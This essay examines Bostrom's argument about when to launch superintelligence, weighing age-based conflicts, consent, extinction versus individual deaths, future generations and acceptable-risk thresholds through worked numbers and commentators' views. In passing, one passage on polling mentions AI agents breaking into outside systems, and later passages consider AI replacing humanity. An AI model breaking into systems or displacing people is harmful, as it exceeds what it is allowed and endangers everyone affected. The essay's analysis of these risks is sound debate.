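Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The comparison fits every person now alive, but not the species. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years, but there will probably still be billions of people, because more are born each year than die. A failed launch would leave nobody alive. The surgical patient has no comparable future to lose, because their life ends whether they refuse the operation or die during it.

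Humanity could still be ill in another sense, if something other than AI is likely to wipe it out. Bostrom thinks this danger exists and will probably grow as people develop other powerful technologies. The timing formula gives a rough idea of how large it would have to be to favor launching at once. Suppose a successful launch would remove the danger completely, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching at once would then give humanity the best chance of long-term survival only if its yearly chance of extinction from other causes were above about 10%.

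At a hazard of 1% a year, the species should wait about 17 years and launch at a risk of 9%. At 0.1%, it should wait 38 years and launch at a risk of just under 1%. These hazards are illustrative, and nobody knows the true figure. But a species with a one-in-ten chance of dying out every year would be unlikely to last a decade, and few people believe that anything except AI puts humanity in that much danger.

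Bostrom can reply that the patients are the 8.2 billion people now alive, not the species, because the person-affecting view he adopts gives no independent weight to the continuation of humanity. That is consistent, but the average person has 40 years left, rather than the heart patient's several months, and so has time to wait for better odds.

About 63 million of those 8.2 billion people will die in the next year. They are in the position of Riggs's patient, though many do not know it yet. There are roughly 130 other people for each of them. If humanity waits a year while the risk falls from 50% to 45%, the 63 million lose a 50% chance of being saved, which is about 31 million lives on average. Everyone else's chance of survival rises by five percentage points, which is about 407 million lives on average.

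Pratt and Zeckhauser studied a similar problem in medical spending. A dying person will rationally pay almost anything for a small chance of survival, but society would be wrong to spend everyone's money at that rate, because the money is still worth a lot to everyone else. They propose asking what people would agree to before knowing who would be at high risk. If everyone had equal wealth and the lives saved were equally long and good, people would want each dollar to remove the same amount of risk wherever society spent it.

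People choosing a launch date in the same way would not know whether they were among the 63 million. They would have less than a 1% chance of dying during the year, and waiting would raise their overall chance of reaching utopia from 50% to almost 55%, so they would choose to wait. The patient would regret that choice after learning the diagnosis.

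## Old and young in the same gamble

People know their ages, and that is enough to divide them over whether to wait. They could agree to wait if they didn't know whether they would die within the year. In a family with a grandparent of 80, a parent of 45 and a child of 6, a launch would expose all three to the gamble on the same day, so they cannot each choose the risk that suits them.

### Three people, one date

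Suppose again that the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that death rates rise with age. The grandparent has about a 5% chance of dying in the next year, the parent about 0.3% and the child less than 0.02%. If each wants as many expected years of life as possible, the grandparent should choose a launch in three years, the parent in 16 and the child in 34. The table gives each person's chance of reaching utopia.

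| Launch date | Grandparent, 80 | Parent, 45 | Child, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 3 years | 54% | 63% | 64% |
| In 10 years | 39% | 79% | 82% |
| In 16 years | 18% | 82% | 90% |
| In 34 years | Almost none | 57% | 96% |

All three gain from waiting three years, so none of them should want the 50/50 launch today. After that, each extra year of waiting helps the child and hurts the grandparent. If the wait is longer than about six years, the grandparent has a worse chance than if the launch happened today.

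The best date for the three together is just under ten years away, when on average two of them would reach utopia. An average over the whole population hides the conflict even more. With the 15-year wait that was best for everyone together, 77% of people reached utopia, but the chance was 22% for 80-year-olds and 89% for six-year-olds.

If the risk starts at 10% instead of 50%, the family members disagree even about whether to launch today. The grandparent should launch at once, while the parent should wait seven or eight years and the child 27 years.

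Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist, but his main tables give one date for everybody. Commenting on Bostrom's post, DaystarEld complained that the paper really takes the stance of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family".

That criticism is unfair to a paper that discusses age at length, but it is partly right. The model's average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is roughly the risk for a 71-year-old in a rich country. DaystarEld's complaint that the paper neglects other cures for ageing also matters most for the young. If such a cure took 40 years, about 96% of today's six-year-olds would still be alive to benefit, compared with 40% of 45-year-olds and almost no 80-year-olds. The hope of another cure therefore gives children an extra reason to wait that 80-year-olds don't have.

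### The dying husband

In a comment on Grace's post, Riggs imagined someone who would take the 50/50 gamble for the sake of a terminally ill husband. He objected that most people also love someone younger, such as children, nieces, nephews or siblings, and would have to value the husband vastly more than everyone else to accept the gamble. He added that some people might accept it without valuing the husband that much, because they see the suffering in front of them and forget what the gamble could do to the others.

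How much more they would have to value him depends on how long they would otherwise wait. If the husband is certain to die within the year, launching today gives him a 50% chance, and waiting a year or more gives him none. A one-year delay raises each young relative's chance by only five percentage points, so it would take ten of them to offset his loss. But once he has died, the others have no reason to stop waiting after one year. A four-year delay raises three children's chances by a total of about 51 points, slightly more than the 50 he lost.

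A six-year-old can gain at most 46 points, by waiting 34 years. Someone who loved only the husband and one such child, and loved them equally, should therefore narrowly favour launching today. With two children, they would have to value him almost twice as much as each child to favour launching, and with five, almost five times as much. Riggs is right about the direction, but "vastly" is accurate only for people with many young relatives.

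His argument is weaker if the alternative is never launching. The children then gain expected years from the gamble too, so their interests don't conflict with the husband's. They do conflict if later years matter less. On the bounded curve used earlier, the gamble harms each child a little more than half as much as it helps the husband, so the harm to two children outweighs the benefit to him.

### Does care for relatives cancel out?

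Bostrom replies that an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these preferences might be "roughly a wash". He also thinks friendship does not clearly favour either side, because the very old have lost many friends and the very young have not yet made many.

In the family of three, the effects of caring about each other average out to zero if everyone cares equally about everyone else. Suppose each person gives each of the other two half as much weight as themselves. The best date for the three together stays just under ten years away, but most of their disagreement disappears. The grandparent now prefers a launch in about seven years instead of three, the parent in 11 instead of 16, and the child in 13 instead of 34.

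The old and the young probably do not care equally about each other's survival. Knight Lee argued in a comment on Grace's post that most older people care more about their grandchildren surviving than about surviving themselves. A grandparent who gave the child's chance twice the weight of their own would wait about 11 years, even though waiting would cut their own chance to 35%. Few six-year-olds would put a grandparent's chance above their own, and most adults would not want them to.

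Greenblatt guesses that people weigh the deaths of children and younger adults five to ten times as heavily as old people's chance of living to 130. If the child's chance counts five times as much as each adult's, the family's best launch date moves from ten years away to 23. Bostrom offers no evidence that care is symmetrical, and the more likely asymmetry favours a later launch.

### Patterson's syringe

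David Patterson, another commenter under Grace's post, thought many of these arguments look pathological when applied to one person. He has a friend with a six-year-old daughter. Suppose he tells the friend he is about to inject the girl with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her natural lifetime to 200, and then does it. The girl's life expectancy would rise sharply, but her mother would be very upset, and so would almost everybody else. Patterson said he is upset with people who want to speed up AI for the same reasons.

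If the girl would otherwise live to 80, the injection raises her average remaining life from 74 years to about 127. She still gains a lot under Bostrom's middle setting for diminishing value, and slightly under the bounded curve. She loses only if distant years count for less. For example, at a 3% discount rate, the injection is a little worse for her than being left alone.

A better objection on her behalf is that she doesn't need to take the injection at six. If she could have the same injection at 60, her average remaining life would be about 122 years, even allowing for the chance that she died before then. By waiting, she would give up very little, live most of an ordinary life first, and be able to decide for herself.

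The mother would be furious if a stranger injected her daughter with even a perfectly safe vaccine, so her anger is also about authority, whatever the odds. But authority does not fully explain the objection either. Many people would still be horrified if the mother had studied the odds and given the injection herself, because they do not think a parent may take a 10% risk with a healthy child's life.

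Many parents would accept the same syringe if the girl had an illness that would kill her at ten, so people may not simply distrust expected values when a child's life is at stake. Another commenter, philh, compared the case to early smallpox variolation, while noting that the numbers differ. Before vaccines, doctors deliberately infected healthy people with smallpox in the hope of causing a mild case. Some died, but natural smallpox killed far more, and parents agreed to variolation for their children. So people accept gambles with children's lives when the danger of refusing is large and near, but resist them when the child is safe for decades and the benefit comes only after that.

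The six-year-old facing a launch is in the same position, which supports her preference for waiting. But in Patterson's case nobody else needs the girl to take the injection now, whereas a launch has one date for everyone. If it is delayed until the six-year-old is 40, her grandparent will almost certainly be dead. Patterson's case shows why nobody should gamble with a child's life for her own sake when she can wait, but it does not settle what a family should do when her waiting means someone else's death.

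### Who is worse off?

One way to settle it is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. This differs from diminishing value, the idea that a hundred dollars may do more good for a poor person than for a rich one. A prioritarian would favour the poor person even if the rich one needed the money just as much, say for a taxi home.

Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier, because they generally benefit from an early launch. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait longer. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap is much smaller when he compares the average years people have left, but the world's poor can still expect to die sooner than the rich.

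The best date for the family depends on which member counts as worse off. It moves from ten years to seven if the grandparent's chance counts double, and to 13 if the child's does. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which length of life could determine who is worse off. The table applies them to the family, using today's death rates.

| Measure | Grandparent | Parent | Child | Who is worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
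| Years remaining | 10 | 35 | 73 | Grandparent |
| Years already had | 80 | 45 | 6 | Child |
| Total years | 90 | 80 | 79 | Child, narrowly |
| Years short of a "full cup" at 70 | 0 | 25 | 64 | Child |

Counting the **years remaining** favours the grandparent and an earlier launch. It seems unfortunate to be about to fall ill and die.

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count the years already had, which favours the child. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim merely for having lived less. Their claims look equal, or the 20-year-old's may be stronger because death is closer.

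Counting **total years** gives those two patients equal claims, which Bostrom finds more plausible. He argues that it also favours an earlier launch in rich countries. Medicine will probably improve during a child's lifetime, so people who are now about 80 can expect the shortest lives overall. In poor countries, where many infants die, he is not sure whether it favours an earlier or a later launch.

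The table shows how much this depends on medical progress. At today's death rates, the grandparent has the longest total life of the three because they have already survived the risks of dying before 80. Medicine would have to add about 11 years to the child's life to reverse the order. If it added far more, through a cure for ageing in 30 years, those who died before the cure would be much worse off than those who lived to see it. Priority would then clearly favour the grandparent, but the child would also have a stronger reason to wait.

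On the **full cup** view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. Bostrom says this would make the best launch date significantly later. A successful launch would be worth less, and the young would have priority. An early launch would risk depriving them of years that the old have already had.

The effect is large if we take the view strictly and count only years before 70. Suppose life after success is as good as now. Compared with never launching, the parent should then accept a risk of at most 7% and the child at most 3%. The grandparent has nothing at stake. On this view, people who call a 10% risk insane are right, at least on behalf of anyone under 45. But if success also made life twice as good, the limits would rise to about 54% for the parent and 52% for the child, so even a strict believer in the full cup could take the 50/50 gamble.

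Bostrom rejects the full-cup idea because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. He also cites the hospital patients aged 80 and over who were reluctant to give up some of their remaining life for better health. When researchers asked again a year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

This is convincing about whether later years are good for the person who lives them, but less so about fairness. The philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams discussed a related view called "fair innings", and Bostrom cites their work from 1985 and 1997. On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life and anyone who dies before reaching it has been cheated, so people who would otherwise miss out should have priority for health care. Someone can agree that the grandparent's next year would be as good as the child's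 and still think that the child should come first.

Bostrom points out that a fair innings depends on what is normal. If people normally lived to 500, someone who died at 80 would have been cheated. This makes the fair innings view awkward to apply to a launch that would change what is normal. Before the launch, the grandparent has had a fair innings and the child has not. If the launch succeeds and people live for 1,400 years, a grandparent who died at 85 waiting for it will have had only a small fraction of a normal life.

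### Do older people want faster AI?

If people's views followed their own interests as these models describe them, support for speed should rise with age. A forum post introducing the paper, *Nick Bostrom*, observed that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy and predicted that old leaders would have an extra incentive to rush.

Surveys of the American public show no such pattern. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and the result was consistent across generations. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 61% to 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

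Polls that do find an age difference disagree about its direction. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in May, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought development was too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), which reports a poll taken a few weeks later, also found older people less content with the pace.

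By late September the order had reversed in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the figures as 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those 60 and over. Opinion may have shifted over a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, or the pollsters may have reached different people. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), based on a poll from the same month, found that views did not closely follow age.

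Older Americans are more hopeful than younger ones about the benefits relevant to this gamble. The table comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of about 1,300 adults in the spring and again in the summer.

| Opinion | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 43% | 63% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 69% | 50% |
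| AI will be bad for the United States | 47% | 30% |
| The government regulates AI too little | 74% | 70% |

With 200 to 300 people in each age group, the four-point difference on regulation could easily be due to chance, but the 20-point difference on medicine is probably real. Older people expect more from AI medicine, but they want regulation about as much as younger people do.

Bostrom anticipates that people's stated preferences may not match their self-interest. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be after it arrives. An old person may care about a grandchild or generations not yet born. Others may misjudge their interests or say what sounds respectable. The young also have reasons to dislike AI that have nothing to do with lifespan, above all the threat to their jobs.

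Slowing AI down may not be against an old person's interests. The 80-year-old grandparent who puts the risk at 50% should still want to wait three years, and only one who puts it much lower should want to launch at once. None of these polls included a question about a launch that could end ageing or kill everyone, so a respondent who said "too fast" may have been thinking of chatbots, data centres or a grandson's career.

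## One gamble taken for everyone: consent, extinction and people not yet born

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to rise for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

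When Häggström was writing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström compares him with the driver and thinks Altman has the stronger duty of restraint. Nobody knows the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe. A useful product is worth more than five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. Altman also had not asked the people he would put at risk, as the driver did.

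The driver's offer is terrible. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death shortens life by an average of 146 days, in return for five minutes. The story combines two complaints: the odds are bad, and the driver needs permission. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 50/50 launch is a good bet, which leaves only the question of permission. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and will die unless the taxi reaches the hospital in time. Jumping at a 1% risk may then be right, but the driver should still ask the others.

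### Who would have to agree

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can cover projects that affect the whole world. If everyone had a veto, one refusal among 8.2 billion people would stop the launch of a superintelligent AI, and the same rule would have stopped much of the technology that made the world rich. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they did not agree to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong name, because individuals cannot opt out.

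Häggström asks for democratic consent to the gamble. That would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a lot about it, and he says neither condition is met. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom's paper, he suggested the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he finds "a bit much".

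A majority vote would still leave billions of people exposed to a risk they had voted against. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, so adults would have to decide for the people who gain most from waiting. The result would also depend on which alternative voters were offered. Someone might accept a 50% risk if the alternative were never launching, but refuse it if the alternative were a safer launch in ten years.

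Häggström's threshold applies to launching but not to waiting, although roughly 63 million people will die in the next year and some of them would vote to launch. One reason to treat the two differently is that voters who choose to wait can change their minds a year later, when more than 99% of them will still be alive, but nobody can reverse a failed launch. This doesn't help the people who die during the year, but requiring a majority for every year of waiting would make launching the default, which would also need justifying.

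Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and he finds the omission shockingly elitist. He also doubts that most people want what the models assume they want. He expects that an average person would rudely dismiss the question of what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He says it would be paternalistic to defend the models by claiming that people are confused about their own preferences, and he rejects a version of this paternalism that would accept a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

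His average person is a guess, and the readers who answered Caplan's questions about immortality gave limits from about 5% to 90%. But such wide disagreement makes consent more important, because any single level of risk would be far too high for many people.

Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that answer applies here too. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor "maximally legitimate", so he thinks the main question is how the people involved might nudge it.

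The first point is right. A voter in Häggström's election would need to know the break-even risk, and knowing it gives no company the right to act. But the second point partly supports Häggström. If a legitimate vote is unlikely, the readers who can act on Bostrom's numbers are the few who run AI companies, and Häggström particularly worries about the effect on Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for going faster. Bostrom found this plausible and said that staying "on message" was not his strength.

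### One coin for everyone, or a coin for each person

In all these models, a launch kills everyone or nobody. A reader of Caplan (2018) retold a thought experiment by the economist Steven Landsburg about whether it matters that everyone shares the same fate. Aliens have conquered Earth and demand that every human face a 50% chance of instant death. You may flip either a separate coin for each person or one coin for the whole species.

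Each person's chance of dying is the same whether everyone flips a separate coin or one coin decides for all. With separate coins, the number of deaths will almost certainly be within 150,000 of 4.1 billion. With one coin, either nobody dies or all 8.2 billion people do, though the average is still 4.1 billion.

The reader argued that someone who adds up suffering should choose a single coin for everyone, because it never leaves anyone behind to grieve. In seven cases out of eight, separate coins would leave at least one member of a family of four mourning another. Yet the reader believed that everyone instinctively prefers separate coins, and concluded that people want the species to survive even at enormous personal sacrifice.

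Landsburg's second case does not involve extinction. Couples with no other family or friends ask you to make sure that exactly one partner dies, so that the survivor can remember the other. The reader thought that adding up happiness favours secretly arranging for each couple to live or die together. If real couples made this request, the wish for somebody to carry on would extend beyond the survival of the species. But these couples are invented, and many real ones might prefer to live or die together.

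Bostrom's go/no-go model gives a 97% risk of extinction the same score as a launch certain to kill 97% of people. The commenter who objected to his footnote called the certain killing horrible and the gamble at least as bad, because the gamble could leave no survivors, while the certain killing would leave about 246 million people who could have descendants.

The commenter also tried to remove other differences between the two launches. A lottery could choose the survivors, so that everyone faced the same risk. It could keep families and friends together, and the survivors could enjoy every other benefit of superintelligence. The argument also doesn't depend on a risk as high as 97%. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's timing model recommends launching when the risk reaches 32%, and the commenter compares this to deliberately killing 32% of humanity.

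Bostrom's reply challenges the claim that the gamble is at least as bad. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people with 1,400 years and others with nothing. Some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and they could prefer the single coin because everyone shares the same fate. But it would be odd to prefer everyone's death to the survival of a lucky few on those grounds alone.

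Horror at the certain killing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a launch were certain to kill a random 1% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years, each person's prospects would be excellent, but many people would still recoil at killing 82 million. Part of the horror must therefore come from the deliberate killing, whatever the odds, and a launch could fail without anyone intending to kill. The argument shows that expected years leave out something important, which Bostrom accepts, but it doesn't establish how much risk is too much.

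### How much worse than separate deaths?

Jones treats a death from cancer and a death from AI as the same loss, and his large cut-offs for longer life depend on this. If extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, the cut-offs fall. Let *k* be the ratio between the two. Jones's 25% cut-off for halving the death rate then becomes

δ = 1/(3*k* + 1).

In Bostrom's go/no-go model, where each ordinary death costs 40 years and success brings 1,400, the break-even risk becomes 1,360/(1,360 + 40*k*).

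| How bad extinction is, compared with as many separate deaths | Cut-off for halving the death rate | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% | 97% |
| 1.6 times | 17% | 96% |
| 10 times | 3% | 77% |
| 34 times | 1% | 50% |
| 100 times | 0.3% | 25% |

Someone who expects success to bring 1,400 years of life can therefore think extinction is ten times as bad as separate deaths and still accept a launch with a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who weighs extinction the same way but expects only a doubled lifespan would have to reject even a 4% risk.

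In a 2019 paper, the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. A commenter under Bostrom's paper cited this as evidence that most people are not longtermists.

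People who gave this answer may still have some special concern about extinction. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so a person can call the first step worse and still think that extinction is up to 1.6 times as bad as the deaths alone. Answers also changed with the wording. When the researchers told people that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived, about three-quarters found the second step worse. Many people seem not to think about the lost future until someone mentions it, so it is hard to say what an informed majority would accept.

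### Why descendants make extinction different

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out when a rational person should treat their own death and everyone's death differently. Each person has a yearly chance *m* of an ordinary death, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of extinction. A selfish person then multiplies the value of anything a year away by

(1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*).

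The two risks enter in the same way, so a selfish person has no reason to prefer separate coins. Someone who cares about their whole line of descendants also counts births, at a yearly rate *b*:

(1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*) × (1 + *b*).

If births replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only the extinction risk remains. Children can enjoy what a dead parent would have enjoyed, but extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" that values copies of itself. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so births at the replacement rate make up for only part of the loss from deaths.

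Suppose a person's own risk of death and the risk of human extinction are each 1% a year. A selfish person gives an event 50 years away about 37% of its full weight, while a person who cares equally about descendants gives it about 61%. If the extinction risk disappeared, these weights would rise to about 61% and 100%.

A person who learns that the yearly extinction risk is 1% instead of zero should give about 40% less weight to anything 50 years away, including the benefits of work to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that admitting the danger can weaken the incentive to reduce it, which is the paradox in their title. They suggest this helps explain why governments spend so little on such risks.

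They allow one exception. People who believe a measure will itself lower the risk can approve it and become more patient again. A pause before a launch is such a measure if it works, and most of its benefit comes within a few years. The paradox is a bigger obstacle to safety research that would take decades.

The paper also cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, the go/no-go gamble breaks even at a risk of about 7% if life after success is as good as it is now. Someone that impatient would refuse a 10% risk even without considering descendants. But people in such experiments usually choose between rewards over much shorter periods, so the figure may be a poor guide to how they value their own old age.

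### Adding people not yet born

Riggs agreed with Dickens that his one-year rule leaves out people not yet born, and added that valuing them would drastically lower the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had already shown how much lower it would be. On Bostrom's earlier view, delay is also a loss, because people could be using the resources of other galaxies to live good lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could cause would probably last years or decades. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

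Bostrom's advice differs so much between his two papers because he counts different people in each. In a preface to the forum version of the 2026 paper, he says the analysis from the impersonal view, which he left for later, "might never get done".

Even a future far smaller than the astronomical estimates can change the answer to a 50/50 gamble. Suppose that humanity, if it avoids extinction, will last another million years with today's population size. That is a million future years of life for each person now alive. Suppose also that a successful launch leads to a future population of the same size. If a person gives each future year 1% of the weight of a year in the life of someone alive today, the future counts as 10,000 years per living person.

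- **Never launching** is worth 40 + 10,000 = 10,040 years.
- **Launching at a 50% risk** is worth half of 1,400 + 10,000, or 5,700 years.

The person should refuse, but would have accepted if they gave future people no weight. The table shows the break-even risk for other weights.

| Weight of a future person's year | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One ten-thousandth | 91% |
| One thousandth | 57% |
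| One hundredth | 12% |
| One tenth | 1.3% |
| Full weight | 0.14% |

The 50/50 gamble becomes a bad bet once the weight given to future people exceeds about 1/760. A much smaller weight is enough if the future holds 10^16 people, a figure Häggström quotes from Bostrom as a conservative estimate.

How far ahead someone counts future people matters as much as how much weight they give them. Someone who gives full weight to everyone who will live in the next 200 years, but none to people after that, should still accept the 50/50 gamble. The answer would change only if they counted people over more than 1,300 years. Concern for children and grandchildren therefore does not reverse Bostrom's result when the alternative is never launching.

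Even a small weight also makes waiting easier to justify. At a 50% risk and a 1% yearly death rate, a year's delay must cut the risk by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile for people now alive. With the 1% weight from the example, a cut of 0.06 percentage points is enough.

### Do possible people have a claim?

Barnett replied to Dickens that unborn people are merely potential, because our choices determine whether they will exist. He thinks their moral status is far less clear than that of people who exist now or certainly will, and he bases his judgements mainly on people alive today and those who will exist in the near future. In the later discussion of Bostrom's paper, a defender of person-affecting views argued that sincere altruists hold such views, and that it is not obvious that creating happy new people is altruistic while existing people are suffering.

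habryka objected that the person-affecting argument would have worked equally well for any earlier generation. If people with 30 years left had been able to take a gamble with a 90% risk of extinction and a 10% chance of 1,400 years, their expected lifespan would have risen from 30 years to 140. They would have accepted, and we would probably never have been born. Most of us are glad that nobody made that choice. A defender can answer that if they had, nobody would exist to regret it. That is consistent, but it requires us to say that the loss of everyone born since would not have counted against their gamble at all.

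Future people still count in the calculation when we are unsure whether they matter. Someone who sees a 1% chance that future years matter fully and a 99% chance that they don't matter at all would give them an average weight of 1%, which was enough to reject the gamble above. Some philosophers dislike averaging over moral views because a view with enormous stakes can determine the result even when other views seem far more plausible.

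Barnett also argues that if AI replaced humanity, there might still be a vast population of AIs with lives that matter. He does not favour humans over AIs in the distant future, so for him a failed launch might pass the future to AIs rather than destroy it. If those AIs were as numerous and mattered as much as the humans they replaced, the 10,000 years in the example would count on both sides and cancel out, leaving the original case for the gamble. Greenblatt answered that even on a view like Barnett's, some of these futures could be many orders of magnitude better than others. An AI that filled the universe with something nearly worthless would still have destroyed almost all the value.

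### When future people favour the gamble

In the worked example, humanity was certain to reach its million-year future if it never launched. Without that assumption, counting future people can favor launching. With future people weighted at 1%, the 50/50 gamble is again better than never launching if humanity has less than about a 57% chance of lasting without superintelligence. The gamble also improves if superintelligence would allow a much larger population, such as by settling other planets. In both cases, a later, safer launch may be better still, since it offers the same long future at lower risk.

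David Thorstad questions the assumption that humanity has a long future. His paper *High risk, low reward* concludes, in Riley Harris's summary, that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. For example, if humanity has a 10% chance of dying out every century, and this never improves, it can expect to last only about another 1,000 years. If that is the expected future both without the launch and after a successful one, the break-even risk of the launch is about 57% even for someone who gives future people full weight, so they should accept the 50/50 gamble.

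People who think the next few centuries are extremely dangerous cannot assume that humanity will survive for a million years unless they have a reason to expect the danger to pass. Superintelligence could be that reason, but then a successful launch would be better than not launching for future people as well as for those alive now.

Häggström sympathizes with longtermism but considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. He sees no need to discuss people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone alive by 2030. But in the go/no-go model, someone who counts only living people and expects success to bring 1,400 years of life loses the strongest argument against a 50/50 launch. They have to rely instead on consent, caution about their own lives or the chance of better odds later.

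### Binder's rule for the whole species

Damon Binder's model from 2021 compares launching now with launching later on behalf of humanity as a whole. Its goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives to have a long future, so individual lifespans do not appear in it. If λ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and *p*(*t*) is the risk of a launch after *t* years, humanity succeeds with probability

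exp(−λ*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The first factor falls while humanity waits, and the second rises as safety improves. Humanity should launch when the chance of a successful launch is growing by the same proportion each year as the background risk removes. If the launch risk falls at a steady rate *r*, that happens at

*p* = λ/(λ + *r*).

Bostrom's timing model has a similar formula but uses the rate at which individuals die, which is much higher than most estimates of λ. So if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people now alive should launch when the risk is 19%, but the species should wait until the risk falls to about 9% if λ is 1%, or 1% if λ is 0.1%.

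In Binder's model, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence no matter how dangerous it remains, because otherwise humanity is certain to die out. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for the species. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the danger, and the model leaves out fates worse than extinction.

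Binder also noticed that safety research can backfire when decision-makers care mostly about their own survival. Suppose new research cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. A developer who counts only people now alive would have waited at 25% but launches at 15%, although humanity would do better if the developer waited until the risk was below 1% or 9%. The research then leaves humanity worse off, provided that safety work would otherwise have continued. This is a reason to pay attention to who controls the launch, but a poor reason to stop safety research, because competitors might have launched at 25% anyway.

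### Limits that people state

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%.

Some readers thought he was estimating the danger from AI. He then gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity was about the same or higher, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". His limit applies to a gamble for knowledge, so it does not show what risk he would accept for a thousand years of life.

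Häggström doesn't give a number for his limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one product at a time. If each new model carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 0.06%. Anyone who proposes a limit should therefore say whether it covers a single system or the whole transition to superintelligence.

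Other people set far lower limits on acceptable risk. One commenter on Grace's post called any extinction risk above one in 10,000 over a century absurd and thought one in a million would be reasonable, but was deliberately ignoring the benefits. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

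The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar decision when they considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Three physicists who studied the danger found it very unlikely, but still wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in July 1945 without asking the public.

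### Limits that regulators set

Regulators of other technologies usually set limits well below the risks in this debate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Its ceiling for workers, who have more choice about the danger, is one in 1,000. Aviation rules require a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

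A Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals comes close to answering Landsburg's question about coins. It allows an accident that kills ten people about once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 once in a billion years. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. The guideline therefore treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as 100 times as bad as 1,000 deaths in accidents that kill ten people each.

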